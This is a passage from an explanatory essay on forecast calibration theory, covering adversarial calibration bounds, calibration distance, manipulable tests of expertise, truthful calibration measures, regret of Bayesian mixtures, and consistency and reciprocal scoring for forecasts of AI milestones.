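One technique is early stopping. As soon as the calibration error reaches some level *B*, the adversary separately adds up the excesses (from groups with too many events) and the shortfalls (from groups with too few). At least one of these totals must be *B*/2 or more. If it is the excesses, the adversary makes every remaining event happen. If it is the shortfalls, the adversary prevents every remaining event. In either case, no later forecast can reduce that total.

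The other is sidestepping. If events forecast at 50% have happened more than half the time, the adversary switches to events with a 75% chance, so forecasting 50% again would probably increase the excess. The adversary next moves to 62.5% or 87.5%, depending on the direction of the error at 75%. But each step halves the available range, so there is soon no room for more. The full proof protects only some of the errors from cover-ups, which leaves room for many more steps.

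### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced this contest to a simpler game on a row of *n* cells. Each cell stands for a range of probabilities, from low on the left to high on the right. A plus in a cell means that events forecast in that range have happened too often, and a minus means too rarely. The pointer plays the adversary's part and the labeller plays the forecaster's. In each round:

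1. The pointer chooses an empty cell, which represents the true probability of the next block of events.
2. The labeller may erase any minus to its left and any plus to its right.
3. The labeller puts a plus or a minus in the chosen cell.

An erased sign represents an earlier error that the forecaster can make up for with later forecasts. Suppose events forecast at 40% have happened less than 40% of the time. If the next events have a 60% chance, the forecaster can say 40% for some of them to make up the shortfall. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive, since each surviving sign represents an error that the forecaster could not repair.

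With three cells, the pointer can always save two signs by starting in the middle. If the labeller writes a plus, the pointer moves to the right, where choosing a cell does not endanger the plus, and if the labeller writes a minus, the pointer moves to the left. Repeating this halving on 1,023 cells saves only ten signs, so a good pointer has to lose some signs to save more in total.

In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), Dagan, Golowich and colleagues changed the rules to let the pointer choose a cell again after the labeller has emptied it. They proved that both upper and lower bounds for this version carry over to calibration. If the pointer can save about *n*^β signs in *n*^α rounds, an adversary can force a calibration error of about *T*^((β+1)/(α+2)). If the labeller can always hold the number of surviving signs over *n* rounds below about *n*^(1−ε), some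 forecaster can guarantee an error of at most order *T*^(2/3 − ε/18).

Dagan and colleagues proved that the pointer cannot always save a fixed share of the signs. If it could, the old rate would have been the best possible, because setting α and β to 1 in the first formula gives exactly 2/3. Their labeller divides the row into halves, then each half into halves, and so on. Whenever the pointer moves from the left half to the right, the minuses on the left disappear, so the labeller can write more minuses on the right.

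This was the first improvement on 2/3, but the proof did not give a value for ε. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a simpler strategy for the labeller and a more efficient way to turn it into a forecasting method. They obtained ε = 0.0343, and their exponent is

(2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε) = 0.66294

The bounds on calibration error now stand as follows, leaving out constant factors:

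| Source | Bound |
|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | some forecaster guarantees *T*^0.66667 |
| Dai and Fishelson | some forecaster guarantees *T*^0.66294 |
| Dagan and colleagues | an adversary can force *T*^0.54389 |
| Qiao and Valiant | an adversary can force *T*^0.528 |

The adversary in the third row chooses all the outcomes before the game starts, so errors can grow faster than √*T* even when the adversary doesn't react to the forecasts.

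Lowering the exponent from 0.66667 to 0.66294 matters more to theorists than to scorers, because it would reduce the error on a million questions by only about 5% if the constants were equal. Dagan and colleagues' proof, like Hart's, does not supply a practical method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplies one, with computing time that grows slightly faster than *T*^3.5.

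### Calibration distance

A tiny change in forecasts can change calibration error enormously. If ten of 20 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time has a calibration error of zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1%, 50.2% and so on up to 52%, each forecast forms its own group and is off by about half an event, so the total error is about 10.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed a measure without this problem, and *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) applied it to the game. The calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving all 20 forecasts back to 50% takes a total change of 0.21, so the distance is at most 0.21. Calibration distance never exceeds calibration error, because replacing each forecast with the outcome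 frequency in its group makes the record perfectly calibrated, and the total change equals the calibration error.

Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to order √*T*, but their method was far too slow to use. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*, found a simple one that needs no randomness. It starts from an imaginary forecaster who commits to two neighbouring values on the grid 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m*, ..., 1 and chooses between them after seeing the outcome:

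1. Find two neighbouring values where the imaginary forecaster's record has no shortfall of events at the lower one and no excess at the upper one. Such a pair always exists.
2. Publish either value as the real forecast.
3. Once the outcome is known, add the question to the imaginary record, at the upper value if the event happened and at the lower value if it did not.

An event added at the upper value reduces any shortfall there, and a non-event added at the lower value reduces any excess there. So the imaginary gap at each value never exceeds one event, and the imaginary calibration error is at most *m* + 1, the number of values on the grid. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/*m* each, which gives

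Calibration distance ≤ *T*/*m* + *m* + 1

With *m* = √*T*, this becomes 2√*T* + 1.

This is consistent with the result that every predictable forecaster fails. Against the adversary who makes events happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the method with *m* = 4 can settle into alternating between forecasts of 25% and 50%. All the events given 25% happen, and none of those given 50% do. On 20 questions the calibration error is 12.5, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. But moving the ten forecasts of 25% up to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated, so the calibration distance is at most 2.5.

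### An adversary that matches the √T rate

An adversary cannot force a calibration distance of order √*T* just by tossing coins, the obvious strategy. Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster facing *T* coin tosses can keep the distance to order (log *T*)^1.5 by saying 50% at first and then using slightly different values to offset earlier errors. They proved a lower bound of order *T*^(1/3) by adding early stopping to the coin tosses.

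Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed the gap with a proof partly developed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They work with the smooth calibration error, a measure closely related to calibration distance. Imagine a critic who gives each question a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the forecast. The weights for two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do, so the critic has to treat 50% and 50.1% almost alike. The smooth calibration error is the highest total the critic can reach:

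Smooth calibration error = the largest possible Σ *f*(*p*)(*y* − *p*)

where *f*(*p*) is the weight and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Half of this total is a lower bound on the calibration distance.

Ji and Gu's adversary keeps track of the surplus *S*, the number of events so far minus the sum of the forecasts. The next event happens with probability

*q* = ½ + *S*/(4*r*), where *r* = √*T*/3

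so a surplus of events makes further events more likely. Once *S* reaches *r* or −*r*, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end, which keeps the surplus at least that large.

On 20 questions, *r* is 1.49. Suppose the forecaster forecasts 50% on every question. The first event has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the surplus is 0.5 and the second event has a 58% chance. If the second also happens, the third has a 67% chance. If the third happens too, the surplus reaches 1.5, just above *r*, and the adversary makes all 17 remaining events happen.

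The forecaster might try to keep the surplus small. In each round before the adversary starts repeating outcomes, *S*² grows on average by

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)² + 2*S*(*q* − *p*)

The first two terms are never negative, so the forecaster can hold *S*² down only by making the last one negative. After too many events, that means forecasting above the true probability. But a critic who gives each question a weight of ½ − *p* gains, on average,

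(½ − *p*)(*q* − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)² − *S*(*q* − *p*)/(4*r*)

and the last term here is positive exactly when the forecaster is pushing the surplus back towards zero. With fair coins, the critic would gain only the squared term, which is tiny if the forecaster makes many small adjustments. Against this adversary, the forecaster either lets the surplus reach *r* or gives the critic a total of order √*T*. Ji and Gu conclude that the expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√*T*/155 for every forecaster, and the expected calibration distance at least half that, 9√*T*/310.

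The adversary doesn't need to react to the actual forecasts. Ji and Gu show that an adversary who knows the forecaster's method can do equally well by simulating the game beforehand, using the method's average forecast in each round, and fixing the list of outcomes in advance.

### How many questions the guarantees need

These results establish that the rate for calibration distance is √*T*, but they don't determine the constant. On a long record, the upper bound of 2√*T* + 1 is about 70 times the lower bound. On 20 questions, the upper bound is 9.94 and the lower bound is 0.13.

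The upper bound of 9.94 is hardly better than the 10 from always saying 50%. It assumes a grid with *m* = √20, or about 4.5, but *m* has to be a whole number. With *m* = 4 or *m* = 5, the bound is exactly 10, so on 20 questions the published guarantee is no better than always saying 50%. Hart's bound of 7.0 is lower, and it also applies to the expected calibration distance, since the distance can't exceed the calibration error.

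Two small changes to the simple method improve its bound on short records. The imaginary forecaster says 0% only when the event didn't happen and 100% only when it did, so those two values add no error. The real forecaster can also publish the midpoint of the two neighbouring values, which is 1/(2*m*) from each. The bound then becomes *T*/(2*m*) + *m* − 1, or 5.3 on 20 questions with *m* = 3.

The published bound guarantees an average distance of at most 0.1 per question when 2√*T* + 1 ≤ 0.1*T*, which requires at least 420 questions. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.05 requires at least 1,640.

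| Method | Measure | Bound on 20 questions | Questions for an average of 0.1 | Questions for an average of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | both | 10 | impossible | impossible |
| Hart | expected calibration error | 7.0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | calibration distance | 9.94 | 420 | 1,640 |
| The same, with midpoints | calibration distance | 5.3 | 180 | 760 |

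The question counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Ji and Gu's lower bound does not rule out an average distance of 0.05 even for a single question. An average distance of 0.1 is also a modest target, because the forecasts would have to move by ten percentage points on average to become calibrated. An error of that size would make forecasts of 5% or 10% for unlikely milestones almost useless.

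The other bounds on calibration error do not give question counts, because their proofs leave the constants unspecified. Dai and Fishelson's result says that the error is at most *C* × *T*^0.66294 for some fixed number *C*. The count for an average of 0.1 depends heavily on *C*:

| If *C* were | Questions for an average of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 930 |
| 2 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 860,000 |

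If *C* were 10, the bound on 20 questions would be 73 events, although the calibration error cannot exceed 20. The lower bounds of *T*^0.528 and *T*^0.54389 have the same problem, so they don't give a definite minimum error for a record of 20 or even 1,000 questions.

### When outcomes arrive years later

All these guarantees require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain can do this, but people who forecast AI milestones usually answer many questions on one day and wait years for the results.

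If a forecaster answers all *T* questions on the same day, no method can guarantee a smaller calibration distance than always saying 50%. The adversary can toss a single coin and make every event happen or none, which is the extreme case of outcomes that share a cause. If they all happen, the only perfectly calibrated forecasts are 100% throughout, so the calibration distance is the sum of 1 − *p* over the questions. If none happen, it is the sum of *p*. These two sums average *T*/2 whatever the forecasts are, even if the forecaster randomises.

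Shorter delays do less damage, but the wait can still be very long. Someone who forecasts one benchmark every quarter, a year ahead, can divide the forecasts into four sequences, as with the e-values for inflation forecasts, and run the simple method separately in each one. The four distance bounds add up. Guaranteeing an average distance of 0.1 then takes 420 forecasts per sequence, or about 420 years at one forecast a year. The version with midpoints takes about 180 years. Asking more questions each quarter does not shorten the wait, because questions asked on the same day have to go into separate sequences.

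A long delay also gives the adversary time to read the forecast. The randomised methods work only if the adversary fixes the outcome without seeing the probability, but a company can read a published forecast years before it decides whether to attempt the milestone. In the worst case, the company does the opposite of what the forecast favours, like the snow in Belot's example, and the calibration error is again at least *T*/2. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method doesn't depend on hiding the forecast, so its bound on calibration distance still holds, as long as outcomes arrive in time.

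"Yes" rulings on AI questions tend to come before "no" rulings, so a forecaster who updates the record after every resolution would conclude that their forecasts had been too low. To avoid this, they would have to wait until each question's deadline to record its answer, even when the answer is already known. Annulment also breaks the rules of the game, because the adversary must answer every question and cannot remove one after seeing the forecast.

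## Telling knowledge from a good calibration record

A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can keep the average calibration error small over a long enough record, whatever the outcomes. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. A cleverer test may not solve this, because Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very wide class of tests has the same weakness.

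### Sandroni's theorem

A test here is any rule that takes a list of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". The theorem covers every test that meets two conditions:

- It is finite, meaning that it reaches a verdict after a number of questions known in advance.
- It rarely fails the truth. Someone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are.

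Pomatto states in *Calibration and Approachability* that, for any such test, a randomised forecasting method can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence of outcomes, where δ is as small as the forecaster likes. So if a true expert is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of passing, someone who knows nothing can get their own chance as close to 95% as they want.

A single question with ε = 5% shows why. To avoid failing some true experts too often, the test can fail a forecast after a "yes" only if the forecast was 5% or lower, and after a "no" only if it was 95% or higher, so anyone who says 50% passes.

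With more questions the proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's did for calibration:

1. The forecaster plays a game against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. The forecaster wants to pass the test.
2. Suppose the adversary has to announce a strategy first. It may be a lottery, such as a coin toss that decides whether every milestone has a 10% chance or a 30% chance.
3. A lottery over probabilities is itself just a set of probabilities. In this example the first milestone has a 20% chance, and if it happens the second has a 25% chance. The forecaster works these out and reports them.
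4. Those forecasts are true, so they pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
5. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do almost as well without the announcement, by randomising.

Sandroni relied on Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which requires the chance of passing to vary smoothly enough with the players' choices. The finite deadline ensures this. The forecaster also has to know the test, and the adversary must not see the forecaster's random draw before fixing the outcome. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a secret test amounts to a lottery over known tests, which is another test of the same kind.

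The theorem doesn't establish how hard the strategy is to compute. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, based on factoring large numbers, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if they could factor those numbers.

### Beating a baseline by a hair

A scorer might instead require the forecaster to get a better log score than a fixed baseline. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, shows how to beat any such baseline without knowledge. With ten yes/no questions, a baseline of 50% on each gives the same probability to all 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it zero probability, and spreads the probability evenly over the other 1,023. The forecaster then beats the baseline unless the chosen sequence comes up, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

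But the winning margin is only ln(1,024/1,023), or about 0.001. Suppose the scorer requires a lead of 3.0 in total log score, the same threshold as for the sceptic's $20. If the baseline is right, no forecaster has more than a 5% chance of reaching that lead, so no ignorant strategy can guarantee a better chance than that. However, a forecaster who knows the baseline is exactly right, and says so, also fails, so the test no longer meets Sandroni's second condition. It now detects knowledge that isn't in the baseline, which is probably what most scorers wanted anyway.

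### Restricting the theories

Pomatto's general solution limits which probabilities a forecaster may report and assumes that the truth lies within the same limits. Suppose everyone agrees that each of 20 independent milestones has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and an expert knows which. The scorer rejects any forecast other than 10% or 90% and compares the rest with those of an imaginary uninformed forecaster who says 50% each time. A forecaster passes by giving the actual outcomes a higher probability than the imaginary one did. In this example, at least 15 of the 20 outcomes must be the ones the forecaster considered more likely.

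The expert passes 98.9% of the time. If a coin toss decides which milestones are likely, an ignorant forecaster passes only 2.1% of the time, however they choose their forecasts. Answering 50% would have let them pass, but it isn't one of the permitted answers. Pomatto proves the general result that non-manipulable tests exist when some average of the permitted theories is sufficiently different from every one of them.

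*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts forecasters to theories that become precise as data accumulate. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely, and the test checks that prediction. Stewart starts from the scorer's own beliefs about how outcomes arise, and accepts a test that fails some true experts as long as those beliefs make such failures unlikely.

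Removing the deadline is another solution, but a much less practical one. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. In a simple version from Pomatto's lectures, the scorer looks for a record that starts with at least *n* "yes" outcomes and later contains a "no". Any theory gives this pattern a probability that shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the scorer chooses an *n* that puts the probability below 5%, and fails the theory if the pattern occurs. Someone who randomises among a few theories is certain to fail if the initial run is long enough and then ends. But the test may never reach a verdict, and it detects only one odd kind of record. It also needs the complete theory. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts made along the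 way, even if the test has unlimited time.

For AI milestones, the difficulty is justifying any restriction. For example, a rule that allowed only smooth trends would fail an expert who correctly foresaw a jump.

### Comparing experts on the same questions

Scorers can avoid such assumptions by testing forecasters against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Their test picks the forecaster with the better total log score, which is the one whose probabilities for the actual outcomes have the higher product. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless their forecasts were close to the true probabilities on all but a fixed number of questions.

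The minimax argument fails here at step 3. When the adversary tosses a coin to choose between 10% and 30%, the ignorant forecaster can still report the average, but the expert knows how the coin landed and gets a better score.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration instead. Its cross-calibration test groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received. If one person says 40% and another says 30% on the same set of questions, the events can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time, so with enough disagreement at least one of them must fail. A true expert passes whatever the others do, while a false expert tested beside a true one fails for all but a topologically small set of true probabilities, "small" in the same sense as in Belot's result about calibration. But the test needs a lot of data, because two forecasters and ten ranges of probability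 give 100 possible pairs, and most sets of AI questions would leave nearly all of them empty.

Both approaches are much weaker if nobody knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always picks a winner. On the four results from the 2022 tournament, it would pick the domain experts by 65 to 1, but that would show they were knowledgeable only if one of the two groups had known the true probabilities. In Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version, two false experts almost never both pass, but one of them may, and true experts sometimes fail.

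Foster and Vohra also warn about rivals who know each other's methods. A forecaster who knows how a competitor will forecast and how the scorer will compare them is again facing a known test. Sandroni's theorem then applies, which is another reason to seal forecasts.

### Calibration measures that reward dishonesty

Calibration measures can also give a forecaster who knows the true probabilities an incentive to report different ones.

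The last section described someone who covered up bad luck on coin tosses by giving 50% to events they knew were certain. Under smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike, a forecaster can cover up bad luck using only fair coins. Suppose the first 50 of 100 tosses produce 28 heads, three more than expected. The forecaster knows the coin is fair but gives a 56% chance of heads on each of the other 50 tosses, which produce 25 heads.

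| | 50% throughout | 50%, then 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 3 | 0.18 |
| Total Brier score | 25 | 25.18 |

The dishonest forecasts are three heads too high in total, which almost exactly offsets the earlier excess. The Brier score gets slightly worse, as it should.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it. They also want it to be complete, meaning that correct forecasts get a small penalty relative to the number of questions, and sound, meaning that consistently wrong ones get a large penalty. None of the existing measures they examined had all three. The problem with smooth calibration error arises for any *T* independent events whose chances stay away from 0 and 100%, where honest forecasts get an error of order √*T* and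 a dishonest strategy gets one that grows far more slowly. Proper scores are truthful but not complete, since an honest 50% forecast on a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25 every time.

Their own measure averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the questions, with each question having a 50% chance of being included. Suppose a coin toss is followed by one event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A dishonest one says 50% for the coin and 50% again for whichever certain outcome cancels the error, and so has no calibration error on the full record. But half the time, a random subset includes only one of those two questions, so the errors don't cancel and leave a gap of half an event. The honest forecaster has the same gap whenever the coin toss is included, which is also half the time. The dishonest forecaster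 therefore gains nothing, even if the three questions repeat many times.

In general, the new measure is truthful only up to a constant factor. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. Their simplest example has *n* coin tosses followed by *n* events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each toss, so if every toss comes up tails, the record is badly calibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% on the certain events ends up with a perfectly calibrated record, because half of the 2*n* events happened. A complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the questions must favour this dishonest record once *n* is large. A longer proof covers measures that depend on the order.

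All *n* tosses come up tails with probability 1/2^*n*, so the temptation is very small. Gokul and colleagues build measures that come extremely close to being truthful on long records:

max(calibration error − allowance for luck, 0) + small weight × average Brier score

The allowance removes most of the reward for covering up bad luck, and the Brier term penalizes the false forecasts needed to do it.

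People who answer an AI survey on a single day can't react to earlier outcomes, but they can still lower their expected calibration error by lying. If two independent events have true chances of 40% and 60%, honest forecasts have an expected calibration error of 0.96 events. Forecasting 50% for both puts them in one group and halves the expected error to 0.48. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, 2025) constructs a measure that is exactly truthful in this setting by averaging the calibration error over different ways of splitting the forecasts into two bins. However, the proof assumes independent outcomes, and AI milestones are rarely independent. It is safer to use calibration measures for diagnosis and a proper score for rewards.

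### A guarantee that works on few questions

Calibration guarantees are almost useless with only 20 questions. Guarantees about regret are useful even with four, because they compare a forecaster with other forecasters instead of with the truth. Regret is how much worse a forecaster's total score is than the best total in a comparison group.

Suppose *N* people forecast the same questions. A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each of them a weight of 1/*N*, and its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each resolution, it multiplies everyone's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its successive forecasts multiply together to give the plain average of the *N* people's probabilities for the whole record. Two lines then prove the guarantee:

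mixture's probability for the record = (1/*N*) × sum of everyone's ≥ (1/*N*) × the best forecaster's

mixture's total log score ≥ best forecaster's total log score − ln *N*

The second line is the logarithm of the first. Neither depends on how the outcomes arose, so the bound holds even if the outcomes are correlated, steered or chosen by an adversary, and it doesn't grow with the number of questions. With ten forecasters, the regret is at most 2.3. Over 20 questions, the mixture therefore gives the actual outcomes, on geometric average, at least 89% as much probability as the best forecaster did.

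Here is the mixture of superforecasters and domain experts on the four tournament results, treated as if the thresholds had been fixed in 2022 and the questions had resolved in this order:

| Result | Mixture's forecast | Weight on experts afterwards | Total log score behind the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 50% | 0 |
| MATH | 15.4% | 69.7% | 0.33 |
| MMLU | 19.6% | 88.9% | 0.58 |
| QuALITY | 40.9% | 94.5% | 0.64 |
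| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.3% | 98.5% | 0.68 |

The mixture ends 0.68 behind the experts, just within the limit of ln 2 = 0.69, and 3.49 ahead of the superforecasters. Most of the loss comes from the first two questions, before the weights have changed much.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) uses the same final weight to rank two forecasters. It shows that this is essentially the only ranking that meets a few reasonable requirements, one of which is that neither forecaster should expect the other to be strongly preferred. The 98.5% is the probability that the experts' forecasts were right only if one of the two groups was right and both were equally likely to be right at the start.

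### What delayed resolution costs

The mixture in the table updated its weights after each result, before forecasting the next. The tournament's forecasters had to answer every question by October 2022, and a mixture made on that date would have kept equal weights throughout. Its forecasts would have been 15.4%, 16.1%, 31.8% and 5.5%, putting it 1.54 behind the experts, more than double the limit of 0.69.

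A mixture that never updates can lose up to ln *N* on every question. With two forecasters, the limit on its regret rises from 0.69 for one question to 13.9 for 20.

Partial delays fall in between. If forecasters predict a benchmark every quarter, a year ahead, the scorer can run four separate mixtures, as with the sequences for e-values. Each can lose up to ln *N*, so together they can lose up to 4 ln *N*. With ten forecasters and 20 quarterly forecasts, the mixtures are guaranteed to assign, on average, only 63% as much probability as the best forecaster did, compared with 89% when there is no delay.

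Joint forecasts avoid this loss. On the first day, the mixture can average the groups' probabilities for each complete set of answers instead of averaging question by question. If each group treated the four results as independent, this mixture gives all four together a 0.10% chance, whereas multiplying the four separate averages gives 0.04%. The joint forecast is again only 0.68 behind the experts, because the two-line proof concerns the probability of the whole record and doesn't require waiting for any question to resolve.

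For questions about when an event will happen, the scorer should also update the weights after each quarter without the event. To do this, the scorer multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to the event not happening that quarter, given that it hadn't happened before. Without these updates, the weights would have the same bias as scores based only on resolved milestones.

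### What low regret cannot show

A mixture with low regret scores nearly as well as the best forecaster in its group, but that forecaster may still be poor. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin for which one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After 20 tosses with ten heads, the mixture puts more than 99.99% of its weight on the first forecaster, even though 60% is wrong. Over 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, that forecaster falls 20.4 behind someone who says 50%, and the mixture falls behind by about as much.

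The tournament results have the same problem. The mixture's total log score was −6.89, while forecasting 50% on all four questions would have scored −2.77. A scorer can guard against this by including simple baselines in the group. Adding "always 50%" as a third member raises the limit on regret only from 0.69 to 1.10, and it would have improved the mixture's total to −3.84. The scorer could also add a trend line. The limit grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so each new member raises it only slightly, but the scorer has to choose the members before seeing the outcomes.

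Comparing forecasters with each other can't show whether the best of them is good in absolute terms. Foster and Vohra explain that a proper score can compare two forecasters but can't validate one on its own, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the outcomes were, which the scorer doesn't know.

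## What can be learned before questions resolve

Many AI questions resolve in 2030 or later, but a scorer may have to decide now whom to trust. Some errors are visible before the questions resolve, and the scorer can get outcomes sooner by asking about nearer events.

### Consistency checks

Probabilities that break the rules of probability are wrong however the questions resolve. Suppose a forecaster, Gita, is considering three milestones for the end of 2028: an AI system that reliably completes software tasks that take a person a day, one that does so for week-long tasks, and one that does so for month-long tasks. A system that can do month-long tasks can also do the shorter ones. Gita answers four questions about these milestones, and the scorer will ignore any "if" question whose condition isn't met.

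| Question | Gita's answer | A consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long tasks? | 80% | 82% |
| Week-long tasks, if day-long? | 50% | 57% |
| Month-long tasks, if week-long? | 50% | 62% |
| Month-long tasks? | 40% | 29% |

Gita's first three answers imply a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% chance of month-long tasks, but she said 40% when asked directly. The answers in the last column are consistent with each other, and they would improve her total log score by about 0.05 however many of the three milestones AI reaches. The check doesn't show which answer was wrong. She may be right about the 40% and too pessimistic about the steps leading to it.

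Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed gain as a measure of inconsistency. They describe it as the profit a trader could be sure of making by betting against the forecaster. For someone who gives an event probability *p* and gives its not happening probability *q*, the gain is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from adding up to 100%, but they give 0.057, because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 100%.

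The researchers tested ten rules on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered each question separately, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The underlying questions had resolved by late August 2024, which let the researchers compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A high correlation in this table means that the more inconsistent models were also less accurate:

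| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events, as in Gita's case | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional rules had the highest correlations on both sets of questions, so their success is probably not just luck from trying ten rules. The study covered few models, though, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so general ability could explain the correlations. But error rates on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional checks seem to measure something more specific to forecasting than general ability.

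A forecaster can pass several of these checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules about rewording and opposites, though it fails Gita's check, because three steps at 50% each imply 12.5%, not 50%. When Paleka and colleagues corrected the answers of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to make them more consistent, the answers improved on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on the other rules or on Brier score. A person who expects these checks could likewise make their answers consistent with a calculator, so scorers will learn more if they spread the linked questions through a long survey and offer no reward for consistency. Even then, someone who is certain that AI progress will stop tomorrow can pass every check.

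The correlations come from questions that resolved within months. The researchers have published 3,000 more checks on questions that resolve by 2028, but nobody can know yet whether consistency predicts accuracy over that longer period.

### Reciprocal scoring

A scorer can also compare forecasts with those of a skilled panel. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and scoring each person on how close they come to the other team's median. Someone who believes the other team is careful and accurate does best by trying to forecast accurately, because the right answer is also their best guess at that median.

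They tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of winning $100. In this table the errors are standardised, and lower is better:

| Basis for the prize | Median error of central forecasts | Median error over five percentiles |
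|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first two groups did about equally well on central forecasts (p = 0.40), and both clearly did better than the third. Across the five percentiles, people scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored against the outcome (p = 0.03).

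This shows that people forecast about as well when they expect a reciprocal score. It doesn't show that the people closest to the panel are the most accurate, which a scorer needs to know, but other research supports that claim. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill roughly by strength, and put agreement with peers second, after scores based on outcomes. Consistency is part of the third kind, forecasters' behaviour. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that peer-based scores are almost as effective as real outcomes for evaluating forecasters.

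Peer-based scores fail when the panel is systematically wrong. If the panel says *m*, the penalty for reporting *q* is (*q* − *m*)², so the best report is *m*, even if *m* is wrong. A scorer using the superforecasters as the panel would have penalised the domain experts on all four AI results from the 2022 tournament, though the experts' forecasts were more accurate each time.

The second study by Karger and colleagues shows that teams can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters independently estimated how many US Covid deaths each of 13 policies would prevent that year. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died before October. A forecaster who had predicted either death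 count correctly would have received a poor reciprocal score.

Participants can also game the method. A participant who expects the others to do a quick web search does best by doing the same search and copying the result. Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers. Someone with private information, such as an unpublished benchmark result, does best to ignore it unless the other team is likely to find it too. To reduce these problems, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely, anonymous membership, and more than two teams. In a survey after the Covid study, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

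*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one so that forecasters get feedback within days, but treats the result as an imperfect proxy for accuracy. Because skilled panels have made large errors in the same direction on AI milestones, a scorer should report reciprocal scores separately and never use them in place of known outcomes.

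### When 90% intervals disagree

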